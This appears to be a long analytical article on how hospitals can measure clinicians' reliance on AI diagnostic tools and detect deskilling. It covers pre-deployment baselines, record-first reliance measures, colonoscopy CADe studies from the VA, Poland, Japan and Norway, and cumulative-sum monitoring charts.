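A hospital that has already introduced its tool may be able to rebuild a baseline from old records. In *Effect of computer aided detection device on the adenoma detection rate*, Khouri, Dickson and colleagues (2024) reviewed colonoscopy reports from the three months before and the three months after an academic centre introduced CADe. *A retrospective cohort study evaluating the impact of computer-aided detection* reports individual unaided rates of 28% to 31% for three endoscopists at a rural centre. The smallest of the three endoscopists' records contains 316 colonoscopies, which gives a margin of error of about 5 percentage points.

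Both studies compare unaided work before the software was introduced with aided work afterwards. To check for deskilling, the centres would have to measure unaided work again after introducing the software. Archived records have an advantage over a planned baseline because nobody was making an extra effort for the measurement. But the hospital should choose the period and the exclusion rules before it calculates any rates.

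If the old records aren't good enough, evaluators can measure unaided performance at the same date at sites that don't yet have the tool. The VA roll-out is a good model. According to MedPath's entry for the study, the VA couldn't afford devices for every medical centre, so it allocated them at random. Dominitz and colleagues also gave each control facility a random "deployment date", which let them compare the periods before and after that date at both kinds of site. The study excluded centres that had acquired CADe in other ways or had no pathology results.

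But the study did not measure unaided performance at the equipped facilities after the devices arrived. According to GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*, the study had no data on whether endoscopists used CADe in a given colonoscopy. About three-quarters of the 124 endoscopists who answered a survey said they used it in more than 80% of screening and surveillance colonoscopies. The later ADR of 54.9% therefore includes some unaided colonoscopies that nobody can separate out. The study can estimate the effect of making CADe available, but Dominitz and colleagues say the question of deskilling remains open.

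Measuring ADR again at the equipped facilities with the AI off would have supplied the missing data. Their ADR before CADe was 50.7%. If the new measurement had been 48%, a fall of 2.7 points, subtracting the 0.7-point fall at the control facilities would have left a loss of about 2 points that might be due to the software.

Accounts also differ on how the VA chose the facilities. The article and the registry entry describe random selection, but according to a summary of a talk by Dominitz, the VA gave priority to facilities with lower ADRs and to wide geographic coverage. Both could be true if the VA chose randomly within groups of facilities. If it picked facilities because their rates were low, regression to the mean would account for part of the gain, though probably not much, because the two groups started only about 1 point apart.

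The opportunity for this kind of comparison doesn't last long. The VA has since decided to buy CADe for all its facilities. The talk summary mentions 385 units at 153 of them, and reporting software that now tracks CADe use. Researchers will therefore be able to find colonoscopies done without CADe, but endoscopists may leave it off for unusual patients or when they are short of time, so scheduled AI-off periods would be more reliable. A hospital group that is still rolling out a tool should collect baselines at its remaining sites before they go live.

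A hospital with no usable archive and no comparison site can still measure unaided performance after the tool goes live. It should label the result as a late baseline and state how long each clinician has used the tool, for example "unaided performance after nine months of use". Later rechecks can be compared with this baseline, but it can't show whether clinicians had already lost skill. Stable results afterwards could mean that the loss happened before the first measurement.

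New staff who haven't used the tool can provide a proper baseline before they get access to it. This is especially useful for trainees. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports that an editorial published with the VA study warned that CADe could become a crutch for trainees and hide a lack of skill until someone takes it away. Trainees' first unaided results will show what they could do when they started, but not how good they would have become without AI.

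## Using the baseline to find over-reliance and under-reliance

Once a tool is in use, its software can log how often clinicians' final answers match the AI's, but this agreement rate doesn't show whether they trust the tool too much. Suppose radiologists agree with a fracture-detection tool on 93% of X-rays. Some of those X-rays will show obvious fractures that the radiologists would have found without the tool. On others, the radiologists will have disagreed with the AI at first and then deferred to it, which is sometimes right and sometimes a mistake. Whether they should have relied on the tool depends on who would have been right in each case, and a log of final answers doesn't record what the radiologists would have said alone.

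### Why asking about trust doesn't settle it

Many researchers ask people how much they trust a tool. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies and found 57 that measured trust, 41 of them mainly by self-report.

In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who said they relied more on an AI system also followed its advice more often, but their answers explained only about 18% of the variation in how often they followed it. Even a questionnaire that predicted this perfectly wouldn't show a hospital whether its clinicians follow good advice and reject bad advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, likewise conclude that measurements of trust don't show whether people rely on AI appropriately.

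### Recording the clinician's answer first

The record-first method supplies the missing information. The clinician answers the case alone, and the system locks that answer. Then it shows the AI's output, and the clinician gives a final answer, which may or may not be the same. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, borrowed this sequence from research on how people use advice from other people, and defined two measures based on it:

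relative self-reliance = right answers kept ÷ cases where the clinician's own answer was right and the AI was wrong

relative AI reliance = wrong answers corrected ÷ cases where the clinician's own answer was wrong and the AI was right

A low kept share is a sign of over-reliance, and a low corrected share is a sign of under-reliance. Both measures leave out cases where the clinician and the AI agreed from the start, because nobody can tell whether the clinician was relying on the AI or on their own judgement.

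*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that after a language model gave a biased response, physicians' second answers often stayed the same or got worse. An unchanged answer is a success if the physician's first answer was right and a failure to improve if it was wrong, so evaluators need to count these two cases separately rather than count only changed answers.

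A hospital also needs both measures, because a clinician who always follows the AI has a corrected share of 100% and a kept share of zero. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised the corrected share compared with explanations based on features of the case. But they lowered the kept share by between 1 and 25 percentage points compared with no explanation.

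A trust score can miss a change in behaviour, as Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment may show. They asked 200 people, one of whom they later excluded, to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine, with advice from an AI. Half also saw which words had influenced the AI. The corrected share was 39% in that group and 30% in the other, a difference right at the usual threshold for statistical significance. The kept shares were similar (69% and 72%), and so were the average trust ratings (4.40 and 4.45 on a seven-point scale).

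These measures have rarely been tested on professionals. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies of appropriate reliance, and 20 of them tested novices. The researchers who ran the studies used several competing metrics.

### A worked example with 200 cases

Suppose a radiologist uses the record-first method to judge whether each of 200 X-rays shows a fracture. Experts who haven't seen either answer decide what was correct.

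| First answers | Cases | Final answer right | Final answer wrong | Source of the final errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 148 | 148 | 0 | – |
| Only the radiologist right | 12 | 6 | 6 | Over-reliance |
| Only the AI right | 32 | 24 | 8 | Under-reliance |
| Both wrong | 8 | 0 | 8 | Neither had the right answer |
| Total | 200 | 178 | 22 | |

The radiologist was right on 160 X-rays (80%) alone and 178 (89%) with the AI, so the tool helped. But the kept share is 6 out of 12, which means the radiologist gave up half the correct answers that the AI contradicted. The corrected share is 24 out of 32, or 75%.

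The AI was wrong on 20 X-rays, and the radiologist's final answer was wrong on 14 of them. On eight of those 14, the radiologist had already made the mistake before seeing the AI's output, so only the other six count as over-reliance.

The final answers match the AI's on 186 of the 200 X-rays, or 93%. Agreement would be the same for a radiologist who kept none of the 12 answers that were right when the AI was wrong, and corrected 18 of the 32 that were wrong when the AI was right. That radiologist would be right on only 83% of X-rays, compared with 95% for one who kept all 12 and corrected 30, also with 93% agreement.

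Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only if the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. This radiologist fails that standard, because the AI alone was right on 180 X-rays (90%) and the radiologist using it was right on 89%. To beat the AI, the radiologist would have had to keep more right answers when the AI was wrong than they rejected correct AI outputs, but they kept six and rejected eight. The standard seems too strict for deciding whether to use a tool, since patients are better off when the radiologist is right 89% of the time with the AI than 80% without it. But it does show that the radiologist's judgement added nothing overall to what the AI could do.

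The six lost answers may not reflect poor judgement either. The radiologist and the AI disagreed on 44 X-rays, and the AI was right on 32 of them. Someone who knew only that would do best to defer to the AI every time, which would produce a kept share of zero. Schemmer and colleagues similarly argue that when AI errors have no recognisable pattern and people can't spot them, people should follow whichever party is more accurate overall. So before a department treats a low kept share as a problem, it should check whether the radiologist could have known that the AI was wrong in the lost cases, for example because an old fracture was visible on an earlier X-ray that the software never received.

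Twelve cases are also very few. The 95% confidence interval for a kept share of 6 out of 12 runs from about 21% to 79%. Narrowing it to 10 points either way would take about 96 such cases, which means 1,600 X-rays at the same rates. A department can pool its radiologists' results, or build a test set with more cases that the AI gets wrong. Schemmer and colleagues used an AI that was 86% accurate, but chose reviews so that it was wrong on half of those that participants saw. Clinicians who notice so many mistakes may become more sceptical of the AI than they are at work, so a modest increase in the share of wrong cases is safer.

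### What experiments on reliance have found

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) is the best recent test of whether it matters if physicians see an AI's analysis before or after they answer. The researchers gave 70 US physicians, 39 of them still in training, up to six written cases to diagnose within an hour. The AI was a version of GPT-4 instructed to compare its reasoning with the physician's. In the AI-first group, physicians saw its analysis before they answered. In the AI-second group, they answered using their usual non-AI resources, then saw the analysis and could revise.

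The AI-first group scored 85% on average, and the AI-second group scored 82%. The AI-second group's first answers, the trial's baseline, averaged 75%. The 3-point difference between the groups could be due to chance, because the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points or more.

The averages don't show that some scores fell after the physician consulted the AI. When the researchers looked only at the final diagnosis and proposed next steps, scores in the AI-second group rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. Those 12 may reflect over-reliance, but confirming that would require checking what the AI advised in each case. The researchers also didn't plant any errors in the AI's advice, so the trial is better suited to measuring how much a good AI helps than how physicians cope with a bad one.

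Anyone who copies this design should have the system lock the clinician's answer without passing it to the AI. Physicians in the AI-second group pasted their own answers into the system along with the case, and these seem to have influenced the AI. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the physician's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's supposedly independent list in 48% of AI-second cases, compared with 3% of AI-first cases. If the AI copies the clinician, a case that would have been a disagreement becomes an agreement and drops out of the kept and corrected shares, which count only disagreements.

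Apparent under-reliance can be just as hard to interpret. In the earlier GPT-4 trial, the model alone did much better than the physicians who had access to it. Some of these physicians may never have received the good advice they appear to have ignored. They wrote their own prompts, and the researchers suggested that a lack of skill at this explained the gap. A hospital therefore has to store the output that each clinician saw.

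#### Experts and non-experts with wrong advice

Researchers at MIT, Columbia University and elsewhere deliberately included wrong AI advice in their study, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025). They asked 623 laypeople to tell melanoma from harmless moles, and 153 primary care physicians to diagnose a wider range of skin conditions. The AI's mistakes were real, but the researchers chose each participant's 12 images so that it was wrong on exactly two for each layperson and on two or three for most physicians. They randomly assigned participants to answer before or after seeing the AI's prediction, and to one of four formats, from the prediction alone to an explanation written by a language model.

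The laypeople's accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%. With written explanations, it rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 21.1 points when it was wrong. With a bare prediction, it rose by 8.6 points and fell by 14.6. The written explanations did better overall only because the AI was right on five images out of six. If their effects stayed the same, an AI that gave written explanations and was wrong on more than about 39% of images would have made people less accurate than they were without AI.

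The physicians' results are harder to interpret than the publicity suggests, because a test can't reveal much over-reliance when clinicians are rarely right without AI. Zewe's article for MIT's news office, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that wrong advice did not mislead clinicians, and Xu and colleagues did find almost no fall in accuracy when the AI was wrong. But the physicians' first choice of diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time without AI, so they had few correct answers to lose. The 153 physicians received wrong advice on about 380 cases in total. If they were as accurate on those cases as on the rest, they would have got only about 44 right by themselves.

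The comparison with the 320 medical students is fairer because they did the same task as the physicians. The students deferred to the AI more than the physicians did. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes the effect as fading "sharply, though not completely" with clinical training, which fits the evidence better than the claim that clinicians were immune.

Low accuracy can also be mistaken for deference. Xu and colleagues counted people as deferential if they were right only when the AI was right. They found that these people had been less accurate without AI, and concluded that those who most need help are the easiest to mislead. Their definition almost guarantees this result, though the conclusion could well be true. A physician who is right 11.5% of the time and never looks at the AI would have about a three-in-four chance of getting every case in which the AI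 was wrong wrong too, and would then count as deferential. The kept share avoids this problem because it includes only cases that the person got right alone.

Seeing the AI first made no detectable difference to final accuracy, but it increased the proportion of deferential participants in most groups, by as much as 19 points among physicians given written explanations. The increases among laypeople weren't statistically significant. Zewe reports a suggestion that users give their own hypothesis before they see the AI's. This is clearly right for measuring reliance but less certain for daily work, because Everett and colleagues' AI-first group scored 8.9 percentage points higher than the AI-second group on final diagnoses and next steps.

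#### Other studies of wrong advice

A simulation with 223 health professionals, described in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, compared AI-aided decisions with an unaided baseline. Right advice made a correct decision about ten times as likely, and wrong advice pushed accuracy below the unaided level. Without the baseline, the simulation could not have shown that wrong advice did harm.

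Explanations don't seem to protect people from wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of trials without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Explanations improved overall appropriate reliance by 2 to 4 points, but the paper cautions that this doesn't mean they helped people tell right advice from wrong.

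An older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues is still the usual example of experts being misled. According to Sánchez, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build confidence, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. These gaps overstate over-reliance because they combine the harm from wrong suggestions with any help from correct ones. The AI was also simulated and made far more errors than a hospital would accept, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to current tools.

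### When the AI's output comes first

In some tasks, clinicians have no chance to answer before the AI does. CADe marks a polyp while the endoscopist is still looking. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested a voice system that made suggestions while physicians were still questioning the patient.

A hospital could still run a record-first test on stored cases, with clinicians recording their own judgement before they see the AI's output. But this may make over-reliance look less common than it is in ordinary work where the AI's output comes first. *MDEF-AI* (Karraz and Shahin, 2026) cites an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which making people commit to a judgement first significantly reduced over-reliance.

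The pre-deployment baseline can take the place of the missing first answers. It can't show what a clinician would have said about a particular patient, but it does show how often clinicians get that type of case wrong without help. Let e0 be the baseline error rate for a type of case and e1 the error rate with the AI. Then:

share of right answers lost when the AI is wrong = (e1 − e0) ÷ (1 − e0)

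share of errors corrected when the AI is right = (e0 − e1) ÷ e0

Suppose the radiologist in the earlier example had seen the AI's output first and ended up with the same final answers. The error rate on the X-rays that the AI got wrong would be 14 out of 20, or 70%. If the baseline error rate on such X-rays was 40%, the share of right answers would have fallen from 60% to 30%, a loss of half. On the 180 X-rays that the AI got right, the error rate would have fallen from a baseline of 17.8% to 4.4%, a 75% reduction. Both results match the record-first measures.

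The baseline has to match the type of case, because the X-rays that software gets wrong are often hard for people too. In the example, the radiologist's overall error rate without AI is 20%. That rate would predict four errors on the 20 X-rays that the AI got wrong, and the hospital would attribute the other ten to over-reliance, when only six were due to it. To find the right comparison, the hospital can run the software on the stored baseline cases and see which ones it gets wrong, or use the answers from silent running. If the supplier updates the software, the hospital has to repeat this step, since the new version will make different mistakes.

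The method produces a net figure for a group of cases and can't identify which correct answers the clinician lost by relying on the AI. It also assumes that unaided skill hasn't changed since the baseline. If clinicians have lost skill, the formula will count some of that loss as over-reliance, so the hospital should use a recent AI-off recheck instead if it has one.

#### When the AI finds nothing

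Karraz and Shahin are concerned about clinicians who treat the absence of an alert as reassurance, which they call AI omission trust. In their example, software detects 95% of lung nodules on chest X-rays. If the system asks radiologists for an independent opinion only when it flags something, nobody has to give one when it misses a nodule. The radiologist may look less carefully, and the hospital will later record the miss as an ordinary human oversight. Karraz and Shahin haven't yet tested how common AI omission trust is.

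They argue that asking for a judgement first offers no protection here. That is true when an alert triggers the request, but not in a record-first test, where radiologists answer every case. The software's "no findings" counts as its answer in such a test, so a radiologist who sees that answer and drops a real nodule has a lower kept share. A colonoscopy unit could use recorded videos of polyps that the software misses. If endoscopists miss 30% of these at baseline and 45% when the software is running but marks nothing, they have lost about a fifth of the polyps they would otherwise have found.

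### Whether the first answers are still careful

Clinicians who know they will see the AI's output may put less effort into their first answer. This would undermine the record-first method and could even improve scores on the two reliance measures.

Suppose the radiologist in the example starts only glancing at X-rays before looking at the AI's output. On four of the six X-rays where the radiologist used to give up a right answer, the first answer is now wrong too. The final answers are the same, so accuracy is still 89%. But there are now only eight X-rays where the radiologist was right at first and the AI was wrong, and the radiologist keeps six of those answers. The kept share has risen from 50% to 75%, although the radiologist relies on the AI at least as much as before.

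The locked baseline answers provide a check because clinicians recorded them when no help was coming. In the example, the accuracy of first answers falls from 80% to 78%. A 2-point fall in 200 cases could easily be chance, so a hospital would need to pool many clinicians' results. If the hospital also recorded time per case at baseline, changes in that time may reveal the problem sooner.

Physicians who answered first in the trial by Everett and colleagues knew they would see the AI's analysis next, but there is no sign that this greatly reduced their effort. Their first answers averaged 75%, while physicians with no AI in the earlier GPT-4 trial, which used the same cases and scoring scheme, had a median score of 74%. The two trials had different physicians and graders, so a small drop in effort could have gone unnoticed. Both trials also lasted only about an hour per physician, and a year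 of daily use could have a different effect.

If clinicians' first answers are worse than their baseline, the hospital can give them a matched set of cases and tell them the AI will stay off throughout. If they then do as well as they did at baseline, they had probably been saving effort because they expected the AI's help. If they still do worse, they may have lost some skill.

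## Using the baseline to find deskilling

To check for deskilling, a hospital subtracts the AI-off baseline (B0) from an AI-off recheck (B1). Three colonoscopy studies, from Poland, Japan and Norway, have tried to measure this difference or something close to it. The Polish researchers found a fall in performance and the other two groups didn't, but each group built and used its baseline differently.

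| | Poland | Japan | Norway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endoscopists | 19, all experienced | 53, no novices | 13, of whom 7 were inexperienced |
| Baseline | Records from the three months before the software | Earlier detection rates, used to sort endoscopists into two groups | A planned phase of 1,753 colonoscopies |
| Recheck | Days without the software, while its use continued | Rooms without the software, while its use continued | A planned phase after the software's removal |
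| Exposure | About three months | Three years | About 130 aided colonoscopies each |
| Unaided result | Fall of 6.0 points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5) | No decline over time | No significant change |

### Poland: a fall within three months

Budzyń and colleagues took their baseline from 795 colonoscopies done before four centres introduced computer-aided detection (CADe) in late 2021. Endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 226 of them, an adenoma detection rate (ADR) of 28.4%. The centres then used CADe except on randomly chosen dates. The ADR was 22.4% on those dates (145 of 648 colonoscopies) and 25.3% when CADe was on.

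In the identity from earlier, A1 − B1 = (A1 − B0) − (B1 − B0), the figures are:

25.3 − 22.4 = (25.3 − 28.4) − (22.4 − 28.4)

2.9 = −3.1 − (−6.0)

The same three rates could have occurred without deskilling if the later patients had fewer adenomas and the software made up part of the difference. To attribute the 6-point drop to deskilling, the researchers had to rule out other causes using records not designed for that purpose.

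The recorded differences between patients don't explain the drop in the adenoma detection rate (ADR). According to Zhou, the share of women fell from 62% to 55%. Men have more adenomas, so this change should have raised the ADR by a little under 1 percentage point. After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower than before (odds ratio 0.69, 95% interval 0.53 to 0.89).

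An unrecorded difference between the patients could still explain the fall, but it would have to be large. Age is the strongest predictor in the study, and patients aged 60 or over had 3.6 times the odds of an adenoma. An equally strong predictor could produce the 6-point fall alone only if the share of high-risk patients had dropped by about 25 percentage points. The suspension of a screening programme may have changed who came for a colonoscopy, though Zhou describes the main reasons for the examinations as broadly similar in the two periods. She also notes that it isn't clear whether every later patient examined without CADe was randomly allocated.

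Workload is another possible explanation. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London points out in the Science Media Centre's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the software arrived, so endoscopists may have been more tired or hurried. But if the same 19 people did them all, each endoscopist's load rose from about 14 a month to about 24, or roughly one per working day. That wouldn't exhaust an experienced endoscopist unless other work had grown too. The study had no withdrawal times, so hurry is harder to rule out. The baseline also came mostly from autumn and the recheck mostly from winter, so any seasonal difference in patients or staffing would look like a change in skill.

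Osmani also doubts, more persuasively, that clinicians with more than 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months. The 1,382 later colonoscopies include 734 with CADe, an average of 39 per endoscopist. Each endoscopist had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies before the study. Unless they also used CADe on many patients outside the study, a loss of skill on this scale would have followed very little exposure.

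The study can't show which endoscopists declined, because each contributed only about 42 colonoscopies to the baseline and 34 to the recheck. The number of advanced adenomas didn't clearly change, but there were too few for that to be reassuring. The baseline adenoma detection rate (ADR) was also below the American target of 35%, so Zhou doubts how far the result applies in the United States.

#### The letters and the reply

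The journal printed three letters with a reply from Budzyń and colleagues. In one, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov worried about serrated lesions, which the ADR doesn't count. They also cited an eye-tracking study in which endoscopists' eyes travelled a shorter distance when CADe was on. They took this to mean that endoscopists wait for the software's marks and stop searching systematically. Budzyń and colleagues agreed that the loss might be larger for serrated lesions, which take more mental effort to find, but said that clinical trials would have to test this.

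In a letter, Kyle Lam raised the effect on less experienced endoscopists. The authors replied that the evidence, including their own, was scarce. Davy van de Sande and colleagues, who think clinicians may be redirecting their attention to other parts of the task, asked hospitals to audit performance with and without AI as separate indicators. That advice is useful even if they are wrong about attention, because a combined rate would hide a fall in unaided performance.

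The authors' reply describes the fall as following AI's withdrawal. This is a little misleading, because the centres never withdrew the software. Endoscopists used it on some days and not on others, which matters when comparing Poland with Norway.

### Japan: three years with AI in half the rooms

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* looks like the natural reply to the Polish study because its endoscopists were exposed to CADe for much longer. From January 2021 to December 2023, one Japanese centre had CADe in half of its endoscopy rooms and divided patients equally between rooms with and without it. The 53 endoscopists (*Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al*, 2026) worked in both kinds of room throughout, so people who were still using the software performed the unaided colonoscopies, as in Poland.

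Okumura and colleagues used each endoscopist's ADR from before CADe mainly to classify endoscopists as high detectors (25% or more) or low detectors. They then tracked detection rates over time. In the rooms without CADe, high detectors improved and low detectors stayed about the same.

This is good evidence against a steady decline over three years, but weaker evidence against a fall like the one in Poland, which appeared within three months. If the detection rate drops in the first few weeks and then stays at the lower level, the later trend is flat. A chart will show such a drop only if its target is the rate from before the software was introduced.

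The statistical matching doesn't help with this either. The researchers excluded 13,245 of 18,962 patients, for reasons such as known polyps or inflammatory bowel disease, and matched 2,356 patients who had CADe with 2,356 similar patients who didn't. This makes the aided and unaided groups comparable, but a check for deskilling compares early unaided patients with later ones, and matching across rooms doesn't ensure that those two groups are alike. The matching also leaves an average of only 44 unaided colonoscopies per endoscopist over the three years.

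#### The dispute over missed cancers

Henry and East noted in their letter *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* that endoscopists found serious lesions more often in the rooms without CADe. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), the Japanese researchers confirm the percentages, which were 1.8% without CADe against 0.7% with it for invasive cancer, and 4.6% against 3.0% for high-grade adenomas. They think the patients in the two kinds of room probably differed in a way the matching missed. The cancers averaged more than 20 mm across, a size an endoscopist shouldn't need software to see.

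The percentages don't fit the numbers of patients, however. The reply lists 31 cancers without CADe and 16 with it, but 31 out of 2,356 patients is 1.3%, not 1.8%. A figure of 1.8% requires a denominator of about 1,700, and the figure for high-grade adenomas implies the same number. For the rooms with CADe, the implied denominator is roughly 2,300 to 2,400. So the percentages are probably shares of the lesions found. If so, they exaggerate the difference, because when clinicians find fewer tiny polyps, cancers make up a larger share of the lesions even if the number of cancers is the same.

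Calculated per patient, the rates of high-grade adenomas hardly differ (3.4% without CADe and 3.1% with it). The gap in cancer rates shrinks to 1.3% against 0.7%, and a split as uneven as 31 to 16 would happen by chance about one time in 25. The difference in cancers still deserves a proper trial, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the published P value of 0.001 suggests.

If the rooms did receive different patients, a constant difference would raise or lower unaided detection by the same amount every year, so it would not change the trend behind the deskilling finding. The trend would be misleading only if staff changed how they allocated patients over the three years.

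The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls the study the first robust evidence that long-term use of CADe doesn't deskill endoscopists. "Robust" seems too strong for a single-hospital study whose main result is a trend. The editorial does mention that the study took place at one centre, that it didn't include beginners and that developers of the software were among the researchers. But it wrongly says that the fall in the Polish study was greatest among less experienced endoscopists, when every endoscopist in that study was experienced.

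### Norway: before, during and after

Pedersen and colleagues planned their baseline as the first phase of a trial that ran from November 2021 to June 2025. Each of 13 endoscopists at three clinics worked without CADe, then with it, then without it again, with a target of at least 100 colonoscopies per person in each phase. Six had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the trial, and the other seven had done between 100 and 1,000. The outcome was the share of colonoscopies with at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

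| Group | Before CADe | With CADe | After CADe | Odds ratio, after against before (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |
| All | 29.7% | 31.5% | 30.0% | 0.95 (0.82 to 1.11) |

An odds ratio of 1 means no change. The inexperienced group found more polyps while the software was on, but neither group's unaided rate changed significantly afterwards.

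The intervals show how large a loss the trial can exclude. For experienced endoscopists, the lower limit of 0.76 corresponds to a fall from 28.3% to about 23.1%, or 5.2 points. The limit is a fall of about 4.9 points for inexperienced endoscopists and about 4.0 for both groups combined. The trial's figures therefore make a lasting fall of 6 points unlikely in either group, but a fall of 3 points is still possible in both. A department that had set 3 points as the smallest loss that mattered would have to call the result inconclusive.

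The trial is quite good evidence against a lasting 6-point fall across all 13 endoscopists, but weaker evidence about the six experienced ones, who most resemble those in Poland. The model gave each endoscopist their own starting level but assumed that CADe changed everyone equally, whereas the changes among the experienced six ranged from a fall of 7.6 points to a rise of 13.4. If each person's change counts as one observation, the average for the experienced endoscopists is a rise of 0.5 points, with an interval from about −7 to +8, which includes the Polish fall. For all 13, the average is a fall of 0.7 points, with an interval from −4.8 to +3.4, which excludes a 6-point fall.

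#### Why the inexperienced group seemed to improve

The inexperienced group's unaided rate rose by 4.4 points, yet the odds ratio is close to 1. The two results differ because the endoscopists with higher baseline rates did a larger share of the colonoscopies after CADe. The three with the lowest baseline rates contributed only 17, 25 and 14 colonoscopies to the final phase. If all seven had kept their baseline rates, the group's rate would still have risen from 31.9% to 35.8%.

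The same correction works in the other direction for the experienced group. If no one's rate had changed, the group would have reached 29.0% in the final phase, so its result of 27.2% is a fall of 1.8 points, not the 1.1 that the totals suggest. A fall of this size is well within what chance could produce, but a department that compares only totals could easily miss a real loss.

Pedersen and colleagues also count how many endoscopists "deskilled" and "upskilled". Three inexperienced and three experienced endoscopists did worse after CADe than before. These labels are unreliable for individuals, since two of the three inexperienced "deskilled" endoscopists had just three detections each in the final phase. The share of the inexperienced group's patients with inflammatory bowel disease, in whom endoscopists find few such polyps, also fell from 25.8% to 15.1%, which could have hidden a small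 loss of skill.

The inexperienced endoscopists' final-phase colonoscopies took place on average 17 months after their baseline ones, which further complicates the comparison. People early in their careers might improve over that time without CADe, and because the trial had no unexposed group, it can't show how much.

### Why the results differ

The Polish and Norwegian results are statistically compatible. The interval for the adjusted odds ratio runs from 0.53 to 0.89 in Poland and from 0.76 to 1.12 for experienced endoscopists in Norway. The overlap, 0.76 to 0.89, corresponds to a loss of about 2 to 5 percentage points from a baseline of 28%. The true effect might be the same in both countries, with chance making the fall look larger in Poland and smaller in Norway.

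Pedersen and colleagues prefer the explanation that the loss is temporary. On this view, it appeared in Poland because endoscopists there were still using CADe, and had faded in Norway because they had stopped. This is plausible, but the Japanese endoscopists also used CADe between unaided colonoscopies, for three years, and their detection showed no decline. Some further factor would have to explain the Japanese result, such as a fall too early for the trend to show or something about how that centre worked.

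The simplest explanation for all three results would be confounding in Poland. The existing records are not enough to check this fully, but comparing detection on busy and quiet days would at least test the workload theory.

One addition to Pedersen and colleagues' design could resolve much of this uncertainty. If researchers also switched CADe off on random days during the second phase, they would have unaided measurements of the same people before, during and after exposure. A fall in unaided performance only during exposure would support the idea of a temporary loss.

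Together, the studies make a large and lasting loss unlikely, at least for colonoscopy with the exposures they covered. They don't exclude a smaller loss, or one that comes and goes with the software.

### Watching for a fall with a cumulative-sum chart

These studies compare performance over long periods, but a department would usually want to know sooner if its unaided detection has dropped. A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart is updated after every procedure. The user chooses two detection rates in advance, the baseline and a lower rate that would be worrying. Each result is then given a score based on how much better it fits the lower rate than the baseline.

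For a fall from 28% to 22%, the scores are:

procedure with an adenoma: ln(0.22 ÷ 0.28) = −0.241

procedure without one: ln(0.78 ÷ 0.72) = +0.080

Finding an adenoma lowers the sum and finding none raises it. Ten unaided colonoscopies in a row without an adenoma bring it from zero to 0.80, and an adenoma in the eleventh brings it down to 0.56. The sum can't go below zero. Without that rule, an endoscopist who did well for a year would build up a large negative sum, and a later fall in detection would take a long time to show.

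When the sum reaches a preset limit, the chart signals an alarm. If the true rate has fallen to 22%, the average change per procedure is:

0.22 × (−0.241) + 0.78 × 0.080 = +0.0094

At that pace, the sum takes about 320 unaided procedures to reach an alarm set at 3. That estimate ignores the floor at zero, which cancels some of the downward movement. Including the floor lowers the average to about 230, though chance can make the wait much shorter or longer. If the rate is still 28%, the average change per procedure is −0.0099 and the sum stays near zero most of the time, but a run of bad luck will set off a false alarm about once in 1,800 procedures.

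Only colonoscopies done without AI count towards the chart. Suppose a unit has 20 endoscopists who each do 40 colonoscopies a month, and it switches CADe off for one in ten of them. Each endoscopist then does four unaided colonoscopies a month, and detecting the fall on an individual chart would take nearly five years. With 80 a month on a single chart for the whole department, it would take about three months, with a false alarm roughly every two years. Raising the alarm limit to 5 seems better for a whole department, because false alarms drop to perhaps one in 15 years while the average wait rises to about six months.

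An inaccurate baseline makes the chart less reliable. If an endoscopist's true rate was 26% all along but came out at 28% in the baseline by chance, false alarms will come about every 750 procedures instead of every 1,800. This is another reason to use a long baseline or a shrinkage estimate.

The simple scores also ignore case mix, because they treat every patient alike. A better chart uses each patient's expected rate, given their age, sex and reason for the examination. With the same relative fall in the odds, a procedure without an adenoma adds 0.148 for a patient whose expected rate is 50%, but only 0.028 for one whose expected rate is 10%, so a month with many low-risk patients won't push the sum up unfairly. Including the endoscopist's own baseline in the expected rate also prevents the problem in the Norwegian totals, where the group's rate rose because different people did the work.

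*Impact of an artificial intelligence‐aided endoscopic diagnosis system on improving endoscopy quality* also uses this kind of chart, to plot missed adenomas for six trainees, and Okumura and colleagues used cumulative sums as learning curves. The time a chart takes to detect a change depends heavily on the number of procedures, although the editorial on the Japanese study describes the method as independent of sample size. A user can start a chart without fixing that number in advance, but 44 procedures per endoscopist would rarely be enough to reveal a 6-point fall in one person.

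### Lost skill or less effort

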